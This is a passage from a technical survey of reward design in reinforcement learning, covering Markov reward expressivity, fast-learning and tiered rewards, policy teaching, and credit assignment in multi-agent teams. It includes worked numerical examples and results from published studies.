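If the designer knows the transition probabilities, these constraints are linear in the reward. The value of following $\pi$ is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the agent expects to collect it, and those numbers do not depend on the reward. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, use a matrix form that Ng and Russell derived in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, $P_\pi$ for the transition probabilities under the target policy, and $P_a$ for those when the agent takes action $a$. The constraints are then

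$$\gamma\,(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; \delta$$

in every state where $a$ is not the target action. A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can therefore find the reward, and standard software solves such programs quickly.

Suppose an agent in one of two states, X and Y, can stay or move to the other state at each step. The rewards are $x$ in X and $y$ in Y, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The target policy is to move from X to Y and stay there, which is worth $10y$ from Y and $x + 9y$ from X. If the agent instead stays in X for one step before moving, it gets $x + 0.9(x + 9y) = 1.9x + 8.1y$, so moving at once is better by $0.9(y - x)$. In Y, staying is better than leaving for a step by the same amount. For a margin of at least $\delta$, the designer needs $0.9(y-x) \ge \delta$. A reward of 0 in X and 1 in Y gives a margin of 0.9.

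### Behaviour that no reward can single out

Suppose the target policy is to stay in whichever state the agent is in, X or Y. Staying in X is better only if $x > y$, and staying in Y is better only if $y > x$, so no reward on states alone can make the agent strictly prefer this policy. Zhang and Parkes give this example and point out that a reward on actions as well as states solves the problem. If the agent gets 1 for staying and 0 for moving, staying forever is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. Sorg's reward $R_\pi$ penalises every departure from a given policy, which makes the agent strictly prefer that policy whenever it assigns one action to each state.

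A reward for the specified behaviour may not exist when the designer would accept several policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on earlier history. It proves that no Markov reward can express certain sets of acceptable policies, certain policy rankings or certain trajectory rankings.

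A small case shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and on each visit it turns the lamp red or green. The designer will accept any policy that uses a different colour in each room. Write $V_{RG}$ for the return from red in the first room and green in the second, and similarly for the other three policies. For any Markov reward,

$$V_{RG} + V_{GR} = V_{RR} + V_{GG}$$

because both sides contain the same four rewards with the same discounts. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. A reward of 1 for using a different colour from last time would work, but it depends on history.

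Abel and colleagues also distinguish between making all acceptable policies equally good and only making them better than the rest. Suppose the designer objects only to choosing green in both rooms. If the other three policies have equal returns, then red and green must earn the same reward in each room, so the fourth policy has the same return too. But a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green makes the three acceptable policies better than the fourth. Again with $\gamma = 0.9$, their returns are 10, 5.3 and 4.7, and the fourth policy's return is 0.

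*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for when a Markov reward can make all acceptable policies optimal and no others. The acceptable policies must be exactly those that always choose from a fixed list of allowed actions for each state. In a grid, "always go in the same direction" fails this condition because it allows every direction in each cell but doesn't allow mixing directions across cells. The condition also excludes any task that requires randomness, so no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

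Not every failure is serious. In another example from Abel and colleagues, the designer cares about what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* defines a preference between policies as a preference between their outcomes, and two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same outcomes. The lamp example is harder to dismiss because anyone who walks through the rooms can see the difference.

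### Testing whether a reward exists

A designer can find out whether a suitable reward exists before looking for one by hand. The test by Abel and colleagues works as follows for a list of acceptable policies:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often the agent would take each action in each state, with later visits discounted.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
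3. Use a linear program to find a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same return and beats every fringe policy by as large a margin as possible.
4. If the best margin is above zero, the reward expresses the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

Constraining the fringe is enough because any policy that combines the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. Suppose an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one were both optimal. If the acceptable policy were changed to match the unacceptable one, one state at a time, every policy along the way would also be optimal. The first unacceptable policy reached would belong to the fringe, but the constraints prevent fringe policies from being optimal. With ten states and four actions there are over a million policies, but each acceptable policy has only 30 neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state.

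The test takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. That size includes the list of acceptable policies, which can be very long. If the reward can take only values from a fixed, finite set, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method always solves it in polynomial time. The test can also check whether a single reward works in several environments. Such a reward may not exist even when each environment has a suitable one.

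Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets are probably harder to express with a reward than the tasks people want, which tend to have some structure.

Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several components can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the lamp example, one component could give 1 for red and another could give −1 for red. The designer could then accept only policies that total at least 4 on the first component and at least −6 on the second, which leaves exactly the two policies that use different colours. But an agent that maximises a single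 number cannot use such a reward directly.

### Rewards that are quick to learn from

If one reward makes the target policy optimal, many others do too. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) drew about ten million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a pool of lava. About 5,000 of them made the target policy optimal, and a Q-learner's learning speed varied widely among those. Sowerby and colleagues looked for properties of the reward that predict this speed.

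One criterion is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A learner with noisy estimates is less likely to confuse the two when the gap is large. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the gap by ten, so comparing reward functions by their action gaps makes sense only if all rewards must lie in a fixed range, here −1 to 1.

The other is the subjective discount, the smallest discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ for which the target policy stays optimal at every discount between $\tilde\gamma$ and the real one. A low value means an agent could find the right actions without looking far ahead. In the world of X and Y, the gap at any discount $\gamma$ is $\gamma(y - x)$. If a designer requires a gap of at least 0.01, rewards of 0 and 0.1 have a subjective discount of 0.1, and rewards of −1 and 1 lower it to 0.005.

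Sowerby and colleagues search for a good reward with a linear program that maximises the margin subject to the target policy's constraints at both discounts. They repeat this with different values of $\tilde\gamma$. In the lava grid, the designed reward was 0.61 for the goal, −1 for lava and −0.02 for other steps. A Q-learner ranked the target action highest on 88,364 of its first 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 under the usual reward of 1, −1 and −0.04.

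They also tested a corridor of 60 states with the goal at the far end and a discount of 0.95. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the value of the starting state is only $0.95^{59}$, or 0.0485. Wasting a step there reduces this value by 5%, so the action gap is 0.0024. If the agent instead receives a reward of −1 on every step, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end, which lowers the discounted return by the full 0.0485. The table gives the subjective discount for each reward. Adding a constant bonus along the way raised the subjective discount slightly, while adding designed rewards lowered it.

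| Reward in the corridor | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | None (gap below 0.01) |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.925 |
| 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.924 |
| The same, but −0.7 at every third state | 0.95 |
| The same, but with designed rewards at every third state, rising towards the goal | 0.82 |
| A separate designed reward for every state | 0.21 |

The Q-learner was slowest with the first of these three sparse rewards, as expected, because its estimates started at zero and it had no way to tell which actions it had already tried. The constant bonus at every third state made learning slower than no bonus, while the rising rewards made it faster. Rewarding every state did not guarantee fast learning, since one such reward with an action gap near zero did much worse than the designed one.

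The two measures are useful but incomplete guides. In the lava grid, learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than at the lowest possible one. The measures also matter only because these rewards depend on the state alone. A designer who could reward actions could give 1 for each target action and −1 for any other, which would produce a gap of 2 at every discount.

### Rewards that people can read

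A reward that assigns a separate number to every state and action is hard for a person to check. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) therefore limits how many states may carry a reward. The method, ExpRD, starts from a task that rewards only its goal states and adds rewards to at most $B$ other states. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original one.

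Within this limit, the method looks for the most informative reward. Let $\delta_h(s,a)$ be how much worse action $a$ is than the target action in state $s$ when the agent counts rewards only up to $h$ steps ahead, and let $\delta^*(s,a)$ be the full difference under the original reward. One measure of informativeness is

$$I(R) = -\sum_{h,s,a} \max\bigl(0,\; \delta^*(s,a) - \delta_h(s,a)\bigr)$$

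where the sum covers chosen horizons, such as 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, and all the actions that are not optimal. If the only reward is at a goal 20 steps away, $\delta_4$ is zero and the state contributes its full shortfall. A reward at a well-chosen state in between can reduce it. Potential-based shaping with the optimal values as the potential scores a perfect 0, but it puts rewards almost everywhere.

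For a given set of states, finding the most informative reward is a concave problem with linear constraints, which standard methods solve efficiently. Choosing the states is harder, so Devidze adds them one at a time, picking the state that helps most. Each step requires solving the concave problem once for every state not yet chosen.

### Adapting to what the learner already does

A fixed reward cannot adapt to a learner's progress. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, let an expert redesign the reward after each round of learning. They ask how much one policy-gradient update on the new reward would improve the learner's policy. LIRPG also uses a one-update lookahead, but it estimates the benefit from experience, whereas the expert already knows the target policy and its values.

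Their simplest formula adds up a term for each state and action:

$$\mu_L(s)\,\mu_T(s)\;\pi_L(a\mid s)^2\;\bigl[A(s,a) - \bar A(s)\bigr]\bigl[R(s,a) - \bar R(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\mu_L$ and $\mu_T$ measure how often the learner and the target policy visit the state, $\pi_L$ is the learner's policy, and $A$ is the value of an action relative to the target action. Bars denote averages over the learner's current policy. A reward scores well if it is higher for better-than-average actions in states that both policies visit often.

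Suppose that going right is correct in some state, that going left is worse by 1, and that the new reward gives 1 for going right. If the learner goes right with probability $p$, the state contributes $2p^2(1-p)^2$ times the visit frequencies. This factor is 0.125 when $p = 0.5$ and only 0.0002 when $p = 0.99$, so the expert puts little effort into what the learner already knows. A confidently wrong learner gets just as little attention (0.0002 when $p = 0.01$), because one update would barely change its behaviour.

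Devidze and colleagues proved that adapting the reward speeds up convergence in a simplified setting, and they found the method effective in two navigation tasks. The rewards had to follow a simple structure, such as one value for a whole region or a small decision tree. People could also learn from such rewards, and Devidze and colleagues mention educational games as a possible use.

### Ranking states instead of choosing actions

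These methods require the designer to know how the environment works, and usually to have solved the task already. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) calls this impractical. In its method, the designer only sorts the states into tiers from worst to best, for example lava, ordinary ground and the goal.

This does not determine a single target policy. It does rule out bad ones. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and is strictly better at some point. Zhou and colleagues accept any policy that no other policy dominates. With three tiers, where reaching the goal or an obstacle ends the task, they proved that a reward always leads to such a policy if

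$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{ground}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle term is the return from wandering on ordinary ground forever. Reaching the goal at time $t+1$ instead of $t$ changes the return by $\gamma^t\,[\,r_{\text{ground}} - (1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{goal}}\,]$, which is negative by the inequality. The corresponding change for an obstacle is positive. The agent therefore gains by reaching goals sooner and obstacles later, whatever the transition probabilities are.

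Intuition is a poor substitute for this rule. With rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for ground and 0 for the goal, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted penalty for wandering can reach 9, so falling into the lava can give a higher return than a long walk. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards for the lava grid that ranked the goal above ground and ground above lava, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies.

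With more tiers, each tier's penalty must be more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the penalty of the tier above. For six tiers and $\gamma = 0.9$, suitable rewards are 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1, −111.1 and −1,111.1. Zhou and colleagues tested six tiers in a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal. A Q-learner learned faster with tiers than with a penalty of 1 per step. This is unsurprising because the tiers contain extra knowledge about the flags.

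A fairer comparison used the same tiers as a potential, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged but did far worse at first. In the lowest tier, where the potential is −1,111.1, an agent earns $(1-\gamma) \times 1{,}111.1$, or about 111, on every step it stays there. A learner whose estimates start at zero therefore tends to repeat whatever it tried first. Very high initial estimates removed this problem, but the tiered reward still performed better.

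PPO agents also learned fastest with tiers in three grids that they saw as images, including DoorKey. In a grid with four rooms, five tiers worked best, and performance fell with seven and nine. The researchers had scaled all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which pushed the rewards for the better tiers so close to zero that the agent probably could not tell them apart.

### Teaching an agent with an unknown reward

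Agents such as customers and students have preferences of their own. In policy teaching, the designer has a limited budget and offers the agent payments $\Delta(s) \ge 0$ for being in certain states, to get it to adopt the target policy. The agent maximises its own reward plus the payments.

If the designer knows the agent's reward, a linear program finds the cheapest payments. Suppose the agent's own reward is 1 in X and 0 in Y, and the target is again to move to Y and stay. With a margin of 0.09, the total reward in Y must exceed that in X by 0.1, so the designer pays 1.1 for each step in Y. The discounted cost of these payments, starting from X, is 9.9.

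The designer usually does not know the agent's reward and may not be able to find out by asking. Zhang and Parkes infer it from how the agent responds to payments. The designer guesses a reward that fits the agent's behaviour so far, then offers payments that would induce the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent does not adopt that policy, its new behaviour gives further linear constraints on its reward, and the designer guesses again.

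Suppose the agent's rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that without payments it stays in X and returns there from Y. The designer can infer that X is worth between 0 and 2 more than Y. The designer guesses 1 and offers 1.1. If the true difference is 1.3, the agent ignores the offer, which shows that the difference is at least 1.1. The middle of the remaining range is 1.55, so the designer offers 1.65, and the agent moves to Y. The designer never learns the exact difference and pays more than the 1.4 that would have been enough.

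With many states, the possible rewards form a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. If each guess is at the solid's centre of mass, each failure removes at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the volume. The number of rounds is therefore at most proportional to the number of states times a logarithm of the precision required. For X and Y the bound is about 23 offers, and for 100 states with the same margin it is over 1,100. Computing the exact centre is too hard in practice, but the average of random points from the solid works almost as well. A simpler rule, which keeps the guess as far as possible from every constraint, needed only about ten rounds in a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states.

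*Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to designers who see, or care about, only part of the agent's behaviour. The basic method assumes that the agent plans perfectly, keeps the same preferences and ignores future offers. An agent that considers future offers could turn down the 1.65 in the example in the hope of getting more. Zhang and Parkes say that a simple rule can still teach such an agent if the agent is patient enough and the budget allows.

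A fixed target also keeps the computation manageable. If the designer instead wants to induce whichever policy they value most within a budget, the problem is NP-hard, as Zhang and Parkes found in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*.

### When several policies would do

Insisting on one exact policy can be needlessly expensive. A park keeper who wants walkers to stay off the grass does not care which path they take. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, let the designer forbid certain actions in certain states and accept any policy that avoids them. The designer changes the original reward $\bar R$ to a new reward $R$ and tries to minimise

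$$\lVert \bar R - R \rVert_2 - \lambda\,\rho$$

The first term is the size of the change, $\rho$ is the agent's average return under the original reward, and $\lambda$ sets how much that return matters. Every deterministic policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under $R$ must be admissible.

If the agent's actions do not affect the next state, the designer can treat each state separately. For example, a state might have a forbidden action worth 10 and two permitted ones worth 6 and 3, with $\varepsilon = 1$. The smallest sufficient change, of about 3.5, lowers the forbidden action to 7.5 and raises the better permitted one to 8.5. Lowering only the forbidden action would take a change of 5.

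The problem is NP-hard in general, and so is finding a solution whose cost is close to the minimum. Forcing one given policy is much easier, and Banihashem and colleagues have an efficient approximation for it. Choosing the policy is difficult because 20 states with two permitted actions each already allow over a million policies. Their algorithm starts from the admissible policy with the highest original return and works out the cost of forcing it. It then forbids one of that policy's actions, finds the best remaining policy, and switches to it if the total improves. It repeats this until no such change helps.

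The table shows the quantity to be minimised in three small worlds, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The middle column is for a policy chosen to keep the loss of value small in every state.

| World | Best admissible policy | Smallest loss in any state | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Three goals, the richest forbidden | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

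In the second world, the goals are worth 50, 10 and 5, and the agent is not allowed to take the action that leads to the goal worth 50. The best admissible policy goes to the goal worth 10, but the search returns a policy that goes to the one worth 5. On that route the agent has much less opportunity to reach the forbidden goal, so the designer does not have to outweigh a reward of 50.

The search never does worse than forcing the best admissible policy, but its result may be well below the optimum. It also needs a table of all the states, so it does not yet apply to large problems.

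An agent is guaranteed to avoid forbidden actions only if its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can achieve. A larger $\varepsilon$ extends this guarantee to less capable agents but requires a larger change to the reward. In the single-state example, raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 3 increases the necessary change from about 3.5 to 4.9.

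## Rewards for cooperative teams

In a team problem, one objective reward scores the whole group. The obvious design gives every agent that same reward, but this can make learning hard. If ten robots all receive 1 whenever any of them delivers a parcel, a robot that drives in circles is still rewarded for its teammates' deliveries, so its learning algorithm may strengthen the circling. Teammates also change as they learn, so a robot that relies on another to hold a door open has to adapt when the other stops. The team may also need its members to do different jobs, and identical agents with identical rewards may take a long time to divide the work.

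### The optimal reward problem for a team

Liu, Singh and colleagues addressed these difficulties in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (2012) by letting the designer choose a separate guidance reward for each agent. In Sorg's notation, agent $i$ with guidance reward $R^i$ is $G_i(R^i)$, and the problem for $n$ agents is

$$(R^1_*,\dots,R^n_*) = \arg\max_{R^1 \in \mathcal{R}^1,\,\dots,\,R^n \in \mathcal{R}^n} \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{R_O}(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G_1(R^1),\dots,G_n(R^n)\rangle\,\right]$$

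The history $h$ now records what all the agents did, and one objective reward, $R_O$, scores it. Sorg's guarantee carries over, so if every agent's candidates include $R_O$, the best combination of rewards does at least as well as giving $R_O$ to everyone. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 100 candidates per agent, two agents have 10,000 combinations and five have ten billion.

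The experiments used two UCT planners that could not communicate. Each had a perfect model of the environment but not of its teammate, so it recorded how often the teammate had taken each action and sampled from those frequencies when it simulated the future. Each agent's guidance reward was the objective reward plus a weighted inverse-recency bonus, based here on how long ago the agent was last in its current cell. A positive weight encourages an agent to explore, while a negative one encourages staying put. Each agent started with a weight of zero and adjusted it using PGRD.

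The first environment, Food-Shelter, is a grid of seven rows and five columns. The shelter is in the middle of the bottom row, and food appears at the top of one of five corridors. Each food item is worth 1. The shelter breaks with probability 0.3 at each step, and the team then loses 1 per step until an agent repairs it. If both agents left for a 12-step round trip, the shelter would be broken for nearly ten of those steps on average, so one of them should stay behind.

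Liu and colleagues compared three teams: one with a separate learned reward for each agent, one with a single learned reward shared by both agents, and one with the objective reward. Separate rewards did best at every level of computing time per decision, the single learned reward did slightly worse, and the objective reward did much worse. The computing time included the time spent learning the rewards, so the learned rewards helped even with that time counted, which is called strong mitigation.

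In most runs with separate rewards, one agent's weight became positive and the other's stayed near zero or became slightly negative. The first agent gathered food and the second looked after the shelter. Runs where the weights did not separate this way earned less reward. Agents with the objective reward divided the work just as clearly when their planners searched deeply enough to find the benefit of doing so.

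In their 2014 article, Liu and colleagues gave both agents an extra action, standing still, which is useful at the shelter but wastes the gatherer's time. With the objective reward, the agent that mostly gathered food stood still 1,113 times at one search setting and 683 times at another, compared with 185 and 140 times with learned rewards.

In the second environment, Pursuit, two hunters have to trap a fleeing prey in a corner of a five-by-five grid. Both teams with learned rewards again beat the team with the objective reward, but here a single learned reward did better than separate ones, although in theory separate rewards can do no worse because the designer can always make them equal. The hunters have the same job and need about the same weight. The team with a single reward had only one weight to learn and averaged the gradients from both agents, whereas separate learners had to find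 similar values independently. They did so in most runs, and in the runs where they failed, the hunters caught fewer prey.

Learned rewards also helped when the agents' models of each other were poor. Liu and colleagues tried seven models, each of which predicted the other agent's action from a different combination of the positions of the two agents and the food or prey. Learned rewards beat the objective reward with all seven. The choice of model still mattered. In Food-Shelter, the most detailed model did worse than one that ignored position, and both agents' weights stayed negative on average, so neither explored much.

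### One reward for every agent

Grunitzki, da Silva and Bazzan (2017), in *A Flexible Approach for Designing Optimal Reward Functions*, took the opposite approach and gave all agents the same reward function. Their extended optimal reward problem also lets the solver decide which features the reward should use. The designer lists possible features, and the reward is

$$R = \sum_{k} P_k\, w_k\, s_k$$

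where $s_k$ is 1 when feature $k$ applies to the agent's situation and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ is a weight between −1 and 1, and $P_k$ is 1 if the reward uses the feature and 0 if it does not. The solver is a version of CMA-ES, the evolution strategy in GERS, that handles two objectives. It looks for rewards that lead to good final behaviour and also require little learning effort, measured by the number of decisions the agents make while learning. Its output is a set of Pareto-optimal rewards, each of which can improve on one objective only by giving up something on the other.

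In the test, two Q-learners had to find an object in a seven-by-six grid, grasp it and carry it home together in as few steps as possible. The table compares a standard reward for the task with one the solver found.

| Event | Standard reward | Designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Object reaches home | 1 | 0.77 |
| Agent grasps the object | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Agent hits a wall | – | −0.47 |
| Agent tries to enter the other agent's cell | – | −0.08 |
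| Agent tries to enter the object's cell | – | −0.28 |
| Agent stands still | – | −0.59 |
| Anything else | 0 | −0.23 |

With the designed reward, the agents needed an average of 12.4 steps, compared with 17.83 under the standard reward and an optimum of 12. They also learned with about 30% less effort. The solver left out three of the ten available features. All three were penalties for poor coordination, such as trying to move the object alone, and the agents evidently learned to coordinate without them.

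The reduction in effort does not account for the search, which evaluated 1,000 candidate rewards. If the average candidate took as much effort as the standard reward, the savings would offset the search only after about 3,400 further trainings. The better final behaviour may justify the search sooner. Grunitzki and colleagues picked the reward for the comparison from 102 Pareto-optimal rewards produced by thirty searches, so the result may somewhat overstate the improvement.

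They argue that the method of Liu and colleagues scales poorly because it needs a separate reward for each agent. With ten features, their own solver sets 20 numbers regardless of team size, whereas separate rewards for a hundred agents would have 1,000 weights, ten for each agent. Liu and colleagues reply in effect that each agent adjusts only its own weights, in parallel with the others, so the work per agent does not grow.

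Both claims are correct, but both groups tested only teams of two, so it remains unclear how well the methods would work in a large team. In one method, evaluating a common reward requires training every agent, so each evaluation would take more training in a larger team. In the other, each agent estimates its gradient from a team reward that would depend on more teammates, so the estimates should become noisier.

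Agents with a common reward function can still behave differently, because each applies it to its own situation. This is probably why a single learned weight did nearly as well as two in Food-Shelter. But a common function can assign roles only through features that distinguish the agents, such as which one is closer to the shelter.

### Difference rewards

Another way to assign credit is to reward each agent for the difference it makes to the team. Suppose ten drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, and road B always takes 12. The team wants to minimise the total time. If each driver minimises only their own time, all ten take road A, because 10 minutes is less than 12, and the total is 100 minutes. The best split is six on A and four on B, for a total of $6 \times 6 + 4 \times 12 = 84$ minutes.

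Let $G$ be the team reward, here minus the total time, and let $a$ be the choices of all the drivers. The difference reward for driver $i$ is

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i})$$

where $a_{-i}$ leaves driver $i$ out. With $n$ drivers on road A, they spend $n^2$ minutes there. Without one of them, the rest would spend $(n-1)^2$, so the difference reward on A is $-(2n-1)$. It charges the driver for their own $n$ minutes and for the one-minute delay to each of the other $n-1$. A driver on B delays nobody and gets −12.

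| Drivers on A | Total minutes | Time on A | Difference reward on A | Difference reward on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 5 | −9 | −12 |
| 6 | 84 | 6 | −11 | −12 |
| 7 | 85 | 7 | −13 | −12 |

With six drivers on A, none of them gains by leaving, since −11 is better than −12. No driver on B gains by joining them, because a seventh driver on A would get −13. At any other split, at least one driver gains by switching, so the best split is the only equilibrium.

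This works because $G(a_{-i})$ does not depend on what driver $i$ does, so when driver $i$ switches roads, $D_i$ changes by exactly as much as $G$. The team reward also has this property but is noisier. Suppose the team covers ten such towns and all the other drivers choose at random. Road A is then better than B by 2 minutes on average. For a driver who always takes A, the team reward has a day-to-day standard deviation of about 14 minutes. The other nine towns cancel out of the difference reward, which has a standard deviation of only 3 minutes.

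To calculate a difference reward, the designer has to know what would have happened without the agent, which usually requires a model or a simulator. Difference rewards also do little when success needs several agents at once. Suppose two robots earn 10 for lifting a crate together. If both lift, each gets a difference reward of 10, because the crate would not move without it. A robot that tries alone gets 0, so neither has an incentive to go first. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers in this area also ignore the agents' limits, so they do not look for the reward that best suits a shallow planner or a slow learner.

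The same idea now appears in teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains pairs in which one model reasons about a mathematics problem and the other solves it. It credits each model by comparing the pair's result with the result without that model. This often improved accuracy, but the gains varied across models and datasets. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each agent in words instead of numbers and uses it to revise that agent's policy.

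### What shaping preserves in a team

Potential-based shaping can also give a team more frequent feedback, and each agent may have its own potential. As Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) explain in *TAR²*, two groups of researchers proved in 2011 that such shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of the game unchanged. This follows from the single-agent result, because each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem when the other agents' policies are fixed, and shaping does not change which policies are best for it. Conversely, a shaping reward that does not have this form changes the equilibria in some games.

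However, the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two robots start in the middle of a corridor. The team earns 10 if they meet at the north end, 6 if they meet at the south end, and nothing if they go to opposite ends. If both go south, neither can increase the team's reward by going north alone, so this is an equilibrium even though the team would earn more if both went north.

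A potential that rises towards the north rewards early steps in that direction and makes the better meeting place more likely. A potential that rises towards the south has the opposite effect. Both leave the equilibria unchanged, but the second could lower the team's reward by 4 in every episode. A bad potential only delays learning for a single agent that eventually finds an optimal policy, but the agents in a team may settle on the worse equilibrium and stay there.

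### Learning a reward for each agent

*LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for deep learning agents that receive only a team reward. Each agent has a network that produces an individual reward at every step. The agent learns from the team reward plus a small multiple of this individual reward, and a separate value network, the "proxy critic", estimates the combined return. The individual rewards are trained only to increase the team's return. This training uses the calculation from LIRPG once for each agent, so it also does not account for rewards that help only after many updates.

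In battles from the video game StarCraft II, LIIR outperformed several standard methods, including one that estimates each agent's contribution by comparing its action with alternatives. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the work, noted that many of the agents' learned reward curves overlapped and asked whether the agents would behave differently. The results show that learned individual rewards can help a team, but they are weaker evidence that distinct roles cause the improvement. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) replaced the simple sum of team and individual rewards with a network that combines them according to the situation, and reported better results than several other methods in the same game.

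### Dividing up a reward that comes at the end

Teams often receive a reward only when an episode ends, for example after winning a battle. Kapoor and colleagues divide it among both time steps and agents. If the team earns $R$ in an episode, agent $i$ receives

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; R$$

at step $t$. The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. If a goal is worth 10, a decisive pass might have a time weight of 0.3. The passer might have an agent weight of 0.8 at that step and so receive 2.4, which leaves 0.6 for the teammates.

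A neural network learns the weights by predicting the final reward as a sum of contributions from each agent at each step. Its input includes how the episode ended, so the credit it gives a pass can depend on whether the pass led to a goal. It estimates each agent's contribution by approximating the Shapley value, which is the average difference an agent makes across many possible groups of teammates.

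Kapoor and colleagues' method of dividing the reward learned faster and reached higher returns than four others in three football tasks and three battle tasks. In football, it matched or beat rewards that researchers had designed to give feedback at every step. Performance was worse or less stable when the network could not see the final outcome or when the shares did not have to add up to the true reward.

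They also offer a proof that the method is a form of potential-based shaping and therefore keeps the optimal policies, but the formula alone does not seem to ensure this. Suppose the team earns 10 and one agent's share is half, or 5. If the agent plays more selfishly, the team might earn 9 while the agent's share rises to 80%, or 7.2, so the agent gains by making the team worse off. It still gains if it also receives the full team reward, because its total rises from 15 to 16.2. Potential-based shaping rules this out because the discounted total of the shaping rewards does not depend on the agent's actions. Agents that maximised the sum of their shares would still have the right objective, since the shares add up to the team's reward, but each agent here learns from its own share.

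### Learning a reward from rankings

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, replace each agent's infrequent reward with a learned one that gives feedback at every step. The method alternates between training the agents and training the reward. For the second part, it takes pairs of short trajectories and checks which earned more of the original reward. If $F(\tau)$ is the total learned reward for trajectory $\tau$, the network treats

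$$P(\tau_1 \text{ is better}) = \frac{e^{F(\tau_1)}}{e^{F(\tau_1)} + e^{F(\tau_2)}}$$

as its prediction and adjusts $F$ to agree with the original ranking. All agents share the network, which sees only one agent's observation and action at a time.

Abboud and Gal prove that a learned reward preserves the equilibria if, for every agent and any fixed policies of the others, it ranks the agent's possible trajectories exactly as the original reward does. The proof requires a deterministic environment, because a ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3, an even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 1.5, which beats getting the middle one for certain. Learned values of 0, 2 and 3 keep the same ranking, but the middle outcome is now worth 2 and beats the gamble. Teammates that act at random create such gambles even in a deterministic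 environment, and the agents in the experiments had random policies, so the theorem motivates the method more than it guarantees anything about the trained agents.

The tests used 8 to 32 agents on a 20-by-20 map full of obstacles. Each agent had to reach its own goal, then another, without blocking the rest. The original reward was 0.01 for each step onto a waypoint of the agent's planned route, but agents received the total only every 20 steps. The table shows the total original reward during training with independent PPO learners, alongside the results for no shaping and for a potential based on distance to the goal.

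| Agents | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

The advantage was larger when the reward came less often, and it disappeared when agents received the reward at every step. Despite their high totals, the trained teams reached almost no goals. A team of 16 reached about one goal every two episodes, because the agents had learned to step back and forth, which earned them a waypoint reward half the time. The learned reward accurately reproduced a ranking that favoured this behaviour, and the agents' repetitive experience provided little data for learning about anything else.

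Encouraging much more random exploration helped. Teams of 16 agents then reached about eight goals per episode, and teams of 32 reached about 30. On 50 new maps, teams of 32 had 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, 6.6 with potential-based shaping and 7.8 with no shaping. But Abboud and Gal report the number of goals only for ARMS, so it is unclear how much better ARMS is at reaching them.

### Language models that design team rewards

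Language models can write a team's rewards as programs, as Eureka does for one agent. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, argue that Eureka's summaries of training are not enough for a team because they do not show whether the reward encourages useless actions or credits the wrong agent. They added measurements before each revision of the reward. One measurement replays a recorded moment twice, once with the agent acting and once with it standing still, and compares the rewards.

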